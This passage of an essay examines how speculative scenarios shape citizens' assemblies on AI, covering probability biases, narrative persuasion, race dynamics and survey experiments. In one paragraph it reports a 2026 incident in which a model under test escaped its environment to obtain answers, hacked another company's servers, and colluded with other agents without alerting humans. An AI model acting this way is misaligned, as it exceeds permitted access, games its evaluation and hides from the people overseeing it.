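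The effect has limits, since Carroll's two groups of football fans did not differ in their predictions of the team's record for the season, perhaps because they could base their predictions on what they knew about the team. People in an AI workshop know much less about the event they are asked to imagine, and they spend far longer imagining it than a student does in a short experiment. The effect could well be larger for them, though experiments on elections or football cannot settle whether it is.

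### Detail makes a story more convincing

Readers often think a story is more likely when it has more detail, when they should think it less likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, both in that year. In a separate experiment, 245 students answered similar questions.

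| Event in 1983 | Who estimated it | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Forecasters | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | Forecasters | 0.47% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% |
| Californian earthquake that causes such a flood | Students | 3.1% |

The forecasters who read the longer story judged it more than three times as likely as their colleagues judged the shorter one, even though every future that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one.

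Different experts answered the two versions. A charitable explanation is that reading about Poland helped one group notice a route to the crisis that the other had overlooked. Supporters of scenarios want them to help people in this way.

This can't be the whole explanation, because people also contradict themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students to estimate the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65 per cent of the students gave it the higher figure. The combination seems to feel likely because age helps to explain heart attacks. In a similar question, 58 per cent of students made the error when the age and the heart attack belonged to the same man, but only 29 per cent did when they belonged to two unrelated men.

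Scenario writers connect each event to the next with a believable cause to make the future plausible, but these connections also encourage readers to overestimate how likely that future is.

Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, instead of what percentage, the error rate fell from 65 to 25 per cent. It fell to 11 per cent among students who first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Organisers could adapt this by asking participants to picture 100 ways the next 20 years might go, then to say how many include the scenario's ending, and then how many include the whole story.

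### A story in ten steps

The problem grows with the length of the story. Suppose a scenario begins with a company releasing an AI agent that can run an office, and ends ten steps later with a government that can no longer switch off its own systems. Each step is 80 per cent likely, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true as told is:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 (ten times) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

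If a scenario has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Even if each step were 90 per cent likely, the chance would be only 35 per cent. But a reader may finish the story thinking that the whole thing is likely, because no single step is hard to believe.

This does not show that the ending is unlikely, since the government could lose control in some other way. Say there is a 20 per cent chance of the same ending if the story goes off course at any point. The total chance of that ending is then:

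0.107 + (0.893 × 0.2) ≈ 0.29

Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who use scenarios to judge probabilities tend to favour outcomes that follow from a sequence of likely steps, and to give too little weight to outcomes that could come about in many ways, each of them unlikely. One detailed scenario could therefore leave participants too confident about how a disaster will happen and not worried enough that one will happen.

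Tversky and Kahneman considered scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of judging probability. The distinction matters for value elicitation. Someone can want a right of appeal in a city run by software without believing that such a city is coming, but they need some idea of the odds to decide sensibly how much of this year's budget should go on preparing for it.

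### Absorbed readers find less to object to

Stories may also make people less inclined to argue back. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that when readers' attention, feelings and mental images all centre on the events of a story, they are less willing or less able to stop and dispute what they read.

In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read a nine-page story, adapted from a true account, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. The students then answered questions about their beliefs and how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed readers thought violence was more common than the less absorbed readers did. They were also more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, scoring 96 out of 120 against 87. This second difference narrowly missed statistical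 significance, but reached it when Green and Brock combined the results of three experiments.

Green and Brock tested whether people who already feared violence simply found the story more absorbing. Among 50 students who had stated their beliefs several weeks earlier, those beliefs did not predict how absorbed they became. In another experiment, with 258 participants, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people's beliefs agreed less with the story.

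The evidence that absorption reduces counter-argument is more indirect. In an experiment with 69 participants, the more absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story. This fits the theory, but readers who are enjoying a story may simply be less inclined to look for faults. Green and Brock tried to classify readers' written thoughts as for or against the beliefs in question, but gave up because people wrote things like "Horrifying". In a later review, Green and Appel (2024) still include reduced resistance to persuasion among the processes that may follow from absorption.

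Some of the students in the first experiment were told that the story was a newspaper report, and the others that it was fiction from a literary magazine. The label, printed in bold at the top of the first page, made no difference to how absorbed they were and almost none to their beliefs. Many forgot it or got it wrong, but the results were much the same among those who remembered. Telling participants that a scenario is not a prediction is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself. However, these students read alone, whereas participants in a mini-public have other people to argue with.

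### Vivid writing matters less than critics assume

The evidence that vivid writing causes these distortions is weak. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and found little support for the common belief that vivid information is generally more persuasive than dull information. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) report that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, and that when it does, it can make them either more or less favourable.

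Green and Brock's work suggests one way to reconcile this with the power of stories. They wrote a second version of the shopping mall story that was just as long and kept much of the imagery, but had a clown blowing bubbles who makes the girl giggle. Among 38 students, the average absorption score was 62 for the clown version and 74 for the murder version, on a scale from 15 to 105. The murder is also far more shocking, so this was not a clean test of plot against imagery. Still, critics have better grounds for worrying about what happens in a scenario than about how colourfully it is written. An organiser who cuts the adjectives but keeps a chain of ten causes has probably kept the more misleading part.

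### Whoever writes the scenario sets the agenda

Participants who avoid all these errors can still only discuss the questions in front of them, so whoever writes a scenario has a good deal of control over which questions come up. The organisers of the Brussels jury suspected that this was true of their own jury.

Nordmann argues that opponents of a technology can strengthen this control without meaning to. When philosophers debate whether human enhancement would be good or bad, their audience tends to assume that it is coming. His example is *Better Humans?*, a collection published by the think tank DEMOS, which presents the case for enhancement and then critical responses. The editors raise the problem of hype, but then make practical recommendations that assume ever more radical technologies will arrive. Nordmann thought they should first have recommended finding out what the technologies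 could actually do.

Nordmann and Rip observe that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion of it, because attention from philosophers made their promises more credible. An AI company has a similar incentive to pay for a public discussion about how to share the wealth that superintelligence will create. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and the same rule would be sensible for scenario writers.

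Nordmann and Rip mention social scientists who confront the public with dramatic visions to get interesting responses, and warn that this can make hypothetical developments look real. They also fear that worries about the most futuristic visions will spread to all current work in a field. Someone who has just discussed a rogue superintelligence, for example, might be less willing to trust a program that helps radiologists read X-rays, although the two have little in common.

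Nordmann's remedy is for people to ask why they should accept a particular promise about the future, how credible it is, and whether it would solve a problem they recognise, instead of asking what the future will bring. An assembly could do this by giving its members an AI company's forecast and letting them cross-examine the people who wrote it. The members could then discuss the future without first assuming that the forecast is right.

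### The present is also a frame

The defenders' reply that no way of asking is neutral also applies to the agenda. Without a scenario, participants will talk about AI as it is now, including today's products and complaints. Nordmann would agree, since he thinks people have nowhere else to start. The present situation, he writes, "is not optimal but it is all that we have got". It has the advantages that participants can compare claims about it with their own experience and that no single author invented it, although somebody still has to decide which parts of it go into the briefing papers.

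People tend to treat current arrangements as the natural ones. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord call this status quo bias and propose a way to detect it. Someone who opposes both increasing and reducing a quantity should be able to explain why its present level is best. For example, a person who wants AI to have neither more nor less influence over hospital waiting lists than it has today should have a reason to think today's level is right.

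Nordmann complained that speculative scenarios shift the burden of proof onto people who have not proposed anything. His complaint was reasonable when the proposal was a cognitive enhancement that nobody had invented. It is less convincing for AI, because companies are already changing the situation he wants people to start from, and new systems will arrive even if an assembly makes no recommendation about them. Sarma and colleagues also warn planners against anchoring on comfortable futures that merely seem probable.

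Speculation can also raise subjects that a discussion of current technology would miss. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, a defence of speculative thinking about computing, argues that it can reveal important values and prompt questions that would otherwise be overlooked. People who talk only about today's chatbots have little reason to ask whether some decisions should stay with humans however good the machines become, and the companies that hope to sell those machines are unlikely to raise the question.

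## Whether citizens' assemblies on advanced AI should decide or only advise

Most citizens' assemblies so far have only advised governments. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, want to go further. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace at which companies develop the most powerful AI.

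*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. By September 2026 the idea had support inside the industry. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Both promised independent evaluators employee-level access to their systems.

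Landemore and Tang doubt that such promises can stop the race, because the companies' race with each other is part of a larger one between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding regulation by saying that China would win if they slowed down, so ending the international race would remove the main excuse for the domestic one.

### The race as a stag hunt

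Landemore and Tang compare both races to a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and would leave only for fear that another hunter will.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the game works for two AI companies, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

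| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by slowing down too (4 against 3). If B races, A does better by racing (2 against 0). Both companies slowing down is therefore a stable outcome, but so is both of them racing, and which one they reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, A should slow down when:

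4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3

Trust is harder to sustain in a larger group. Suppose there are five companies, and one that slows down gets nothing if any of the others races. If A thinks each of its four rivals is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. This is just under the two-thirds A needs to slow down, so A races, even though all five companies would prefer a shared slowdown and A thinks each rival is probably honest.

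Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Players who can see that the others are keeping to the agreed pace no longer have a reason to break it.

This conclusion depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 to A instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which A does better by racing whatever B does. If A had proof that B had slowed down, A would still race, expecting to win. Landemore and Tang disagree with this picture because a temporary lead in AI might ruin everyone, including the leader. But the players act on what they believe the payoffs are. In September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). Monitoring would not persuade someone who believes that to slow down, because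 they are not playing a stag hunt.

Penalties could turn the prisoner's dilemma version back into a stag hunt. A fine worth 1.5 on any company that races would cut the payoff from racing alone to 3.5, less than the 4 from a shared slowdown. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, makes a related point about Amodei's plan in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

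Tang seems to accept some of this. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, written a week before the joint essay, Tang (2026) says that voluntary pledges let an unconstrained rival pull ahead and that breaking the deadlock takes shared rules. Tang's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, which is a mild form of coercion. Assurance and penalties work better together than either does alone, and a citizens' assembly can supply only assurance.

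### Why a lottery might produce a credible witness

According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could do some of the verifying. But the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports are unlikely to reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A week after the essay appeared, the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

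The argument for choosing members by lottery is that none of the parties picks them. Most members would own no shares in an AI company and would not be seeking reelection, and nobody could bribe them before the draw because nobody would know who they were. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a proposal for governing advanced AI through citizens' juries, also supports random selection as a protection against capture. The Chinese and US governments would each find it harder to dismiss a statement signed by people from Shenzhen and San Francisco than one from the other government's inspectors.

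But a lottery deals with only one source of mistrust. The members can't inspect a data centre, so they would have to rely on technical evaluators, and a government that distrusts the evaluators will distrust an assembly that repeats their findings. Some members would also live under governments that punish dissent. The assembly might more realistically help choose the inspectors, question them in public and report whether their answers were satisfactory. Even this could be difficult if the most important evidence were secret.

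A witness also needs to know what the agreed pace is, and Tang does not want the same pace for all AI. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang wants uses known to be safe, such as translation, to keep accelerating, and computing power meant for the least understood systems to go to safe areas instead. Somebody would have to decide which systems count as rockets, which is a much larger job than checking whether a company has kept a promise.

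### Values for citizens and facts for experts

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would leave only some decisions to citizens. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally good at judging what a society values and how much risk it should bear to get it, but badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, because that needs speed and specialised knowledge and sharing the details with a large group could itself be dangerous.

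Emergencies fall in between, because officials have to act quickly but the public should have some control over what they do. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set the limits of emergency action in advance. An assembly could also judge afterwards whether the institutions involved acted legitimately.

Tang describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under test escaped its test environment to find the answers and hacked into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of AI agents colluded, and none of them tried to alert a human. Although a citizens' assembly could not have traced the intrusion, it could have decided a year earlier whether officials may shut down a company's agents while investigators work, for how long, and whether hospitals that depend on the same agents should get an exemption. Its members would have needed to imagine such an event in advance, whereas a review afterwards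 can rely on what actually happened. This makes setting limits in advance one of the best uses for a speculative scenario.

The division between values and facts is harder to maintain when experts disagree about the facts. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* notes that there is no consensus on what AI's harms and benefits might be, whom they will affect or which matter most. Only the question of which matter most is clearly about values.

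Organisers can keep the division by asking for conditional answers. Suppose an assembly decides that it would accept a one-year delay in releasing a powerful system, even though this would postpone medical benefits, if the delay cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least one percentage point. An expert who thinks it would cut the chance by three points can then tell the government that the assembly's values support the delay, and one who expects a cut of 0.2 points can say the opposite. The members have stated how they weigh earlier medical benefits against a lower risk of catastrophe without having to settle the experts' dispute.

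The government still has to choose an expert. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Tang, and many other people consider such a figure absurd. When estimates are this far apart, almost any threshold the assembly picks will lie between them, so whoever selects the estimate will in effect make the decision. Xiyue's arrangement works best when experts roughly agree, which is also when an assembly's advice is least likely to cause conflict.

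Scenarios make it harder to learn what participants value because they present facts and values together. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, describes month by month how a race to build superintelligence could end in a catastrophic loss of human control. A participant who reads it and asks for a slowdown may care more about safety than about economic growth, or may simply have accepted the story's claim that racing leads to disaster. The recommendation would be the same in both cases, but a government would learn much about the participant's values only in the first.

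Some organisers let ordinary people judge technical evidence anyway. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes plans for an American public assembly in which expert witnesses would write short memos, give presentations and answer questions. Members would not have to pass a test before voting, although the organisers planned to survey them to check whether they had learned from the process. The assembly would give the US government a recommended framework for AI risk, which involves both facts and values. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* goes further and proposes a separate jury for safety review, alongside others for economic change and for rights, and a "meta-jury" to resolve conflicts between them.

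Xiyue's objections are convincing for an incident still under way, but weaker for a slower question, such as whether a company has given good enough reasons to think its next model is safe. Criminal juries regularly decide which of two opposing experts to believe, and an AI jury could do something similar if critics had as much time and access as the company. But a criminal jury considers something that has already happened, whereas an AI jury would have to consider claims about how a new system will behave.

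### The people who did not take part

Even an assembly that kept strictly to values would face an objection from the philosopher Cristina Lafont. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that citizens who did not take part have no good reason to defer to those who did. Members chosen by lottery resemble the population when they first meet, but they then learn and change their minds, as the organisers hope, so by the end they may no longer think like the rest of the population. Other citizens would have to obey conclusions they disagree with, for reasons they have not had a chance to consider, which Lafont calls blind deference.

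Taiwan's 2024 assembly on AI-generated scam advertisements illustrates the gap between participants and the public. In a talk posted on SayIt, Tang recalls that the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people, who deliberated at tables of ten. An idea went forward only if its supporter could convince the nine others at the table. This demanding test gives those ten people a good reason to accept the result, but everybody else in Taiwan heard none of the arguments.

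Lafont's objection matters most when an assembly and the wider public disagree. Hendrix compares five American polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Most Americans would therefore already agree with a global assembly that called for slower development, and would not need to defer to it. But if the assembly called for faster development, officials who obeyed it would be overruling most Americans on the recommendation of a few hundred people.

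Disagreements would more often be over the details. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls only broadly indicate how the public would judge particular proposals. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into American data centres. An assembly can work out such details, but people outside it will have had even less opportunity to consider them.

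Lafont would keep mini-publics but use them to challenge majority opinion, scrutinise officials and warn the public about issues it has neglected, all of which leave the public free to disagree. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* similarly criticises research on AI and democracy, including Landemore's, for concentrating on temporary assemblies. It recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

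Landemore's answer draws on the theory of representation in her book *Open Democracy* (2020). Very few people help write any given law, so citizens of every large democracy already defer to others. She argues that they can have good reasons to accept the decisions of an assembly chosen by lot if everyone had an equal chance of selection, the majority authorised the procedure, and the assembly works in the open. She adds that citizens should also be able to put matters on the agenda or demand a referendum.

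Deference to an assembly need not be blind, but voters can remove a politician who ignores them, while the members of an assembly chosen by lottery go home when it ends. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) says that any structure for governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable. An assembly can be very representative and transparent but still lack accountability. A referendum on its proposals would help a great deal, because everyone would then have a reason to consider the arguments and the power to reject the proposals.

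Arranging this for the whole world is much harder. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, from August 2026, proposes starting with a consultation through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People from many countries would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible. Finally, a global assembly convened by the United Nations would ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

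The resulting constitution would be no more binding on governments than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but countries that ignored it would damage their reputations and might lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on AI chips. Landemore's position is therefore closer to the advisory one than the title of the September essay suggests. Lafont's objection is less serious here because an unenforceable declaration requires less deference than a law, but such a declaration also gives less assurance to a company deciding whether to trust its rivals.

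Landemore admits that the people who answered a chatbot's questions would not represent humanity, and that the values in AI models' answers are often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries researchers have compared them with. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. This is a reasonable defence of a text that people can amend, but it works less well for a decision about the pace of AI, because the assembly could allow a system that causes irreversible harm. The first stage would also depend on the companies whose conduct is in question, so a rival government would have little reason to see the draft as impartial.

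Lafont's objection applies much more to an assembly that sets the pace of AI development than to one that only reports whether companies are keeping to it. People can believe a factual report without giving up their own view of how fast AI should go.

### What each role requires of a scenario

If an assembly's decision will bind parties who distrust each other, they all have to accept the briefing material its members used. Otherwise the losing side can blame that material for the result. An American company, a Chinese ministry and a group that wants to ban superintelligence are unlikely to agree on one story about the next ten years. But they could agree on a set of stories, and each could list the assumptions it disputes beside the text. They should approve the set before the lottery that selects the members, so that nobody yet knows which way the members are leaning.

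With this much control, a company might demand the removal of a scenario in which its own system escapes, and a government might refuse to discuss one in which it uses AI against its citizens. If every party had a veto, the scenarios would probably end up too bland to help the members. A better rule would let parties add objections and alternative scenarios but not delete anything.

An assembly that only advises can use more provocative scenarios, since somebody else will weigh its advice against other evidence before acting. *Europe 2031*, a scenario published in June 2026, gives Europe until the end of that summer to turn its AI policy around or face economic irrelevance within a few years. This would be poor material for a binding vote because it makes taking time to think seem like accepting that outcome. An advisory panel could use it well, provided that members had time to ask whether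 the deadline was real.

Landemore complains that both *AI 2027* and *Europe 2031* leave decisions to a small elite and never address what ordinary people want. She would prefer "a positive story they had a hand in writing". Such a story would be a good way to begin an advisory exercise. It would not be neutral enough for a binding decision on whether to slow down AI development, because people who expect a catastrophe would object to a hopeful story for the same reason AI companies would object to a frightening one.

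Who or what writes the story also matters in a consultation run by chatbots. DemocracyNext warns against asking an AI model what the future could look like and then discussing its answer. The model may narrow the range of futures while appearing to broaden it. Millions of people could then respond to slight variations on the same few ideas.

The same risk exists without chatbots. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a design for global deliberation in which a network of local dialogues follows a common framework and a global report combines the findings. If every group worked from the same scenario, any slant in it would affect all of them, and the report could wrongly present the result as a worldwide consensus. Giving groups different scenarios would make such a slant easier to spot.

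Provocative material is safe only while the result remains advice, because decision-makers can then allow for the material's influence on participants. A minister who commissions a workshop about rogue AI and later cites its conclusions as the public's decision has skipped that step. Organisers can make this less likely by stating in writing, before anyone reads the scenario, who will use the results and how much weight they will carry.

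## What experiments show about vivid scenarios and policy attitudes

A government that wants to account for a scenario's influence on participants needs to know whether the scenario changed how close the issue feels to them, what they think anyone should do about it, or both. In recent experiments, researchers have found it fairly easy to make an issue feel closer, but much harder to predict whether policy attitudes will also change.

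### Stories that people write about their own lives

The clearest evidence comes from Ashkinaze and colleagues, who tested their As-If Machine in two experiments on topics other than AI. They preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. The first experiment, in April 2026, had 1,007 American participants and dealt with cuts to science funding. The second, that August, had 894 participants and dealt with a cyberattack on satellites.

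Participants first answered questions about their lives, such as their health and usual routines. One AI agent turned the answers into the opening of a story in which the event happened to that person. Two more agents worked out the likely consequences and arranged them into a plot. The participant then continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, a fourth agent suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore. Early testers had objected when the software gave them emotions they did not feel, so the designers told it not to. In the finished stories, the software mostly contributed physical detail, while the participants contributed thoughts and worries.

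Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned people to this task or to one of two control groups. One control group read a ready-made story on the same topic, and comparing the task with this group shows whether the personal exercise does more than an ordinary story. The other used the same software to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. Comparing the task with this second group shows how much the exercise changes the attitudes of people who would otherwise not have thought about the topic, apart from any effect of writing with AI.

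The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.5 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 69 per cent of it.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with readers | 0.36 SD | 0.38 SD |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writers | 0.80 SD | 0.90 SD |
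| Policy attitudes, compared with readers | 0.16 SD | 0.54 SD |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writers | 0.10 SD (not significant) | 0.67 SD |

Felt closeness rose by almost the same amount on both topics, but policy attitudes moved several times as far on satellites as on science funding. Closeness seems to have risen mostly among people who would otherwise have thought the issue had little to do with them.

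Organisers of mini-publics often hand out a finished text, so the control groups who read one may be a better guide to how their participants would react. Compared with people who did unrelated writing, those who read a well-written story felt closer to the issue by about 0.44 SD on science funding and 0.52 SD on satellites. Their policy attitudes differed by only −0.06 SD and 0.12 SD, which is small enough to be chance. These figures come from subtracting one row of the table from another.

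Why the personal stories were more powerful is less clear. Unlike the ready-made stories, they were personal and participants had to write them, but they also described different events. In the science experiment, participants wrote about a long wait for a specialist, while readers got a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new immunotherapy. The satellite comparison is fairer, because the readers' text was a NATO workshop scenario that also described a satellite attack. But Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the As-If Machine as a whole, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from vividness.

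### People without settled views change the most

Writing a personal satellite story changed attitudes on several policy questions. People who had written one rated their likelihood of opposing a politician who proposed cutting satellite security funding at an average of 70 out of 100, compared with 59 for readers and 57 for people who had written about something unrelated. They also gave higher priority to cybersecurity grants for state and local governments, at 74 compared with 62 in both control groups.

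Ashkinaze and colleagues think the science stories had less effect because more people had already made up their minds about science funding. American national news outlets published 493 stories mentioning science funding over two years, but only 17 mentioning satellite or space cybersecurity. In the control groups, political ideology explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7 per cent for satellites. Participants in the science experiment were also about twice as likely to mention views they already held.

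This explanation is plausible, but the researchers also changed their questions between the experiments. The satellite questionnaire had seven questions about attitudes, and the science questionnaire had two. One was about how much American science had benefited the participant personally, which isn't a policy question. The other was about what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. The group averages were between 17 and 19 per cent, although the NIH receives less than 1 per cent. People whose answers are that far off are mostly guessing, so random variation in their answers could easily hide a real change in their support for science.

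Differences between participants within each experiment support the same explanation. About half the participants in the science experiment rated their familiarity with the subject at 1 or 2 out of 7. Among them, writing a personal story moved policy attitudes by 0.32 SD compared with reading one, while the effect among more familiar participants was zero. On satellites, the effect was 0.68 SD for less familiar participants and 0.47 SD for more familiar ones, but the tests clearly supported a difference by familiarity only in the comparisons with unrelated writing.

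Newcomers also changed their views the most at a public event about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the event, held one evening at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, gave a 13-minute talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching questionnaires before and after.

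The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which exaggerates the change. People chose between seven ranges, so the median rose by 20 points when the middle answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range.

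Among the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, the mean estimate rose by 12 points and nobody lowered theirs. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. But the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who have just heard several new arguments may decide they knew less beforehand than they had thought.

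The event is weak evidence about the wider public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to report more worry after the talk, even in an anonymous survey. The event also provides little evidence about policy attitudes, because 93 per cent of the audience already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96 per cent agreed afterwards.

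Supporters of scenarios expect them to help most where people have the least experience, and both the As-If Machine experiments and the Harvard survey fit that prediction. The results fit the critics' view equally well, since people who know little about a subject are also the least able to spot a misleading story. Either way, a scenario will probably do little to change whether participants think AI is moving too fast, since many people already have opinions about that. It could do a lot to change their answers to the detailed questions that take up much of an assembly's time, such as who should pay when one company's AI agent damages another's.

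### Why a nearer risk may not change policy preferences

Researchers can try to make a risk feel closer by telling people it will arrive soon. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, as they report in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions by a certain year, which was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast.

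Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for limiting automation, funding job retraining or introducing a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast in Menon and Zhang's experiment were more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but their policy preferences were no different.

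*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. A forecast that AI will replace many workers within two years would probably seem more believable today than it did in early 2024.

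Even people who believe a forecast may have good reasons to keep their policy preferences. Whether a policy is worth its cost depends on more than the size of the risk. In a simple model, a person should support a policy when:

probability of harm × size of harm × share of the harm that the policy prevents > cost of the policy

A scenario that describes only a harm gives readers no reason to change their minds about whether a policy would prevent it. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cost them $100,000 in earnings, and that a retraining programme would prevent 5 per cent of that loss but cost them $1,200 in tax. The programme's expected benefit to them is 0.10 × $100,000 × 0.05 = $500, which is less than the tax, so they oppose it. If a story raises their estimate of the risk to 20 per cent, the benefit rises to $1,000 and they still oppose it. If the story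 instead leaves that estimate at 10 per cent but persuades them that retraining would prevent 15 per cent of the loss, the benefit is $1,500 and they support it.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups read articles explaining how powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, either through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of it. One article focused on the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. A control group answered the questionnaire without reading an article about AI risk.

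The frightening article increased perceived risk the most. In that group, 9 per cent gave the risk to humanity's existence the highest rating, compared with 2 per cent in the control group. The frightening article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Roniger attributes the hopeful article's success partly to its readers' greater confidence that regulation would work and partly to its credibility.

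Tone may therefore influence which policy people prefer, as well as how worried they are. An organiser who used only the frightening article could overestimate how many people want a pause. But the study used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles might explain the results. Roniger also says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

One-sided articles can change beliefs about AI much more than support for regulation. In an American survey experiment from May 2024, 829 people read a mock news article about AI's benefits, 877 read one about its risks, and 1,330 read only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks made people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life 0.80 points more negative, while the one about benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. But the article about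 risks increased the importance people placed on federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the one about benefits did not reduce it.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that optimistic messages did reduce support for regulation. In their experiment, they gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental effects. The positive account also increased support for subsidies to help people adopt AI-enabled technology. Perhaps fewer people had firm opinions about AI and the environment than about AI in general, which would fit the pattern in the As-If Machine experiments.

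### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

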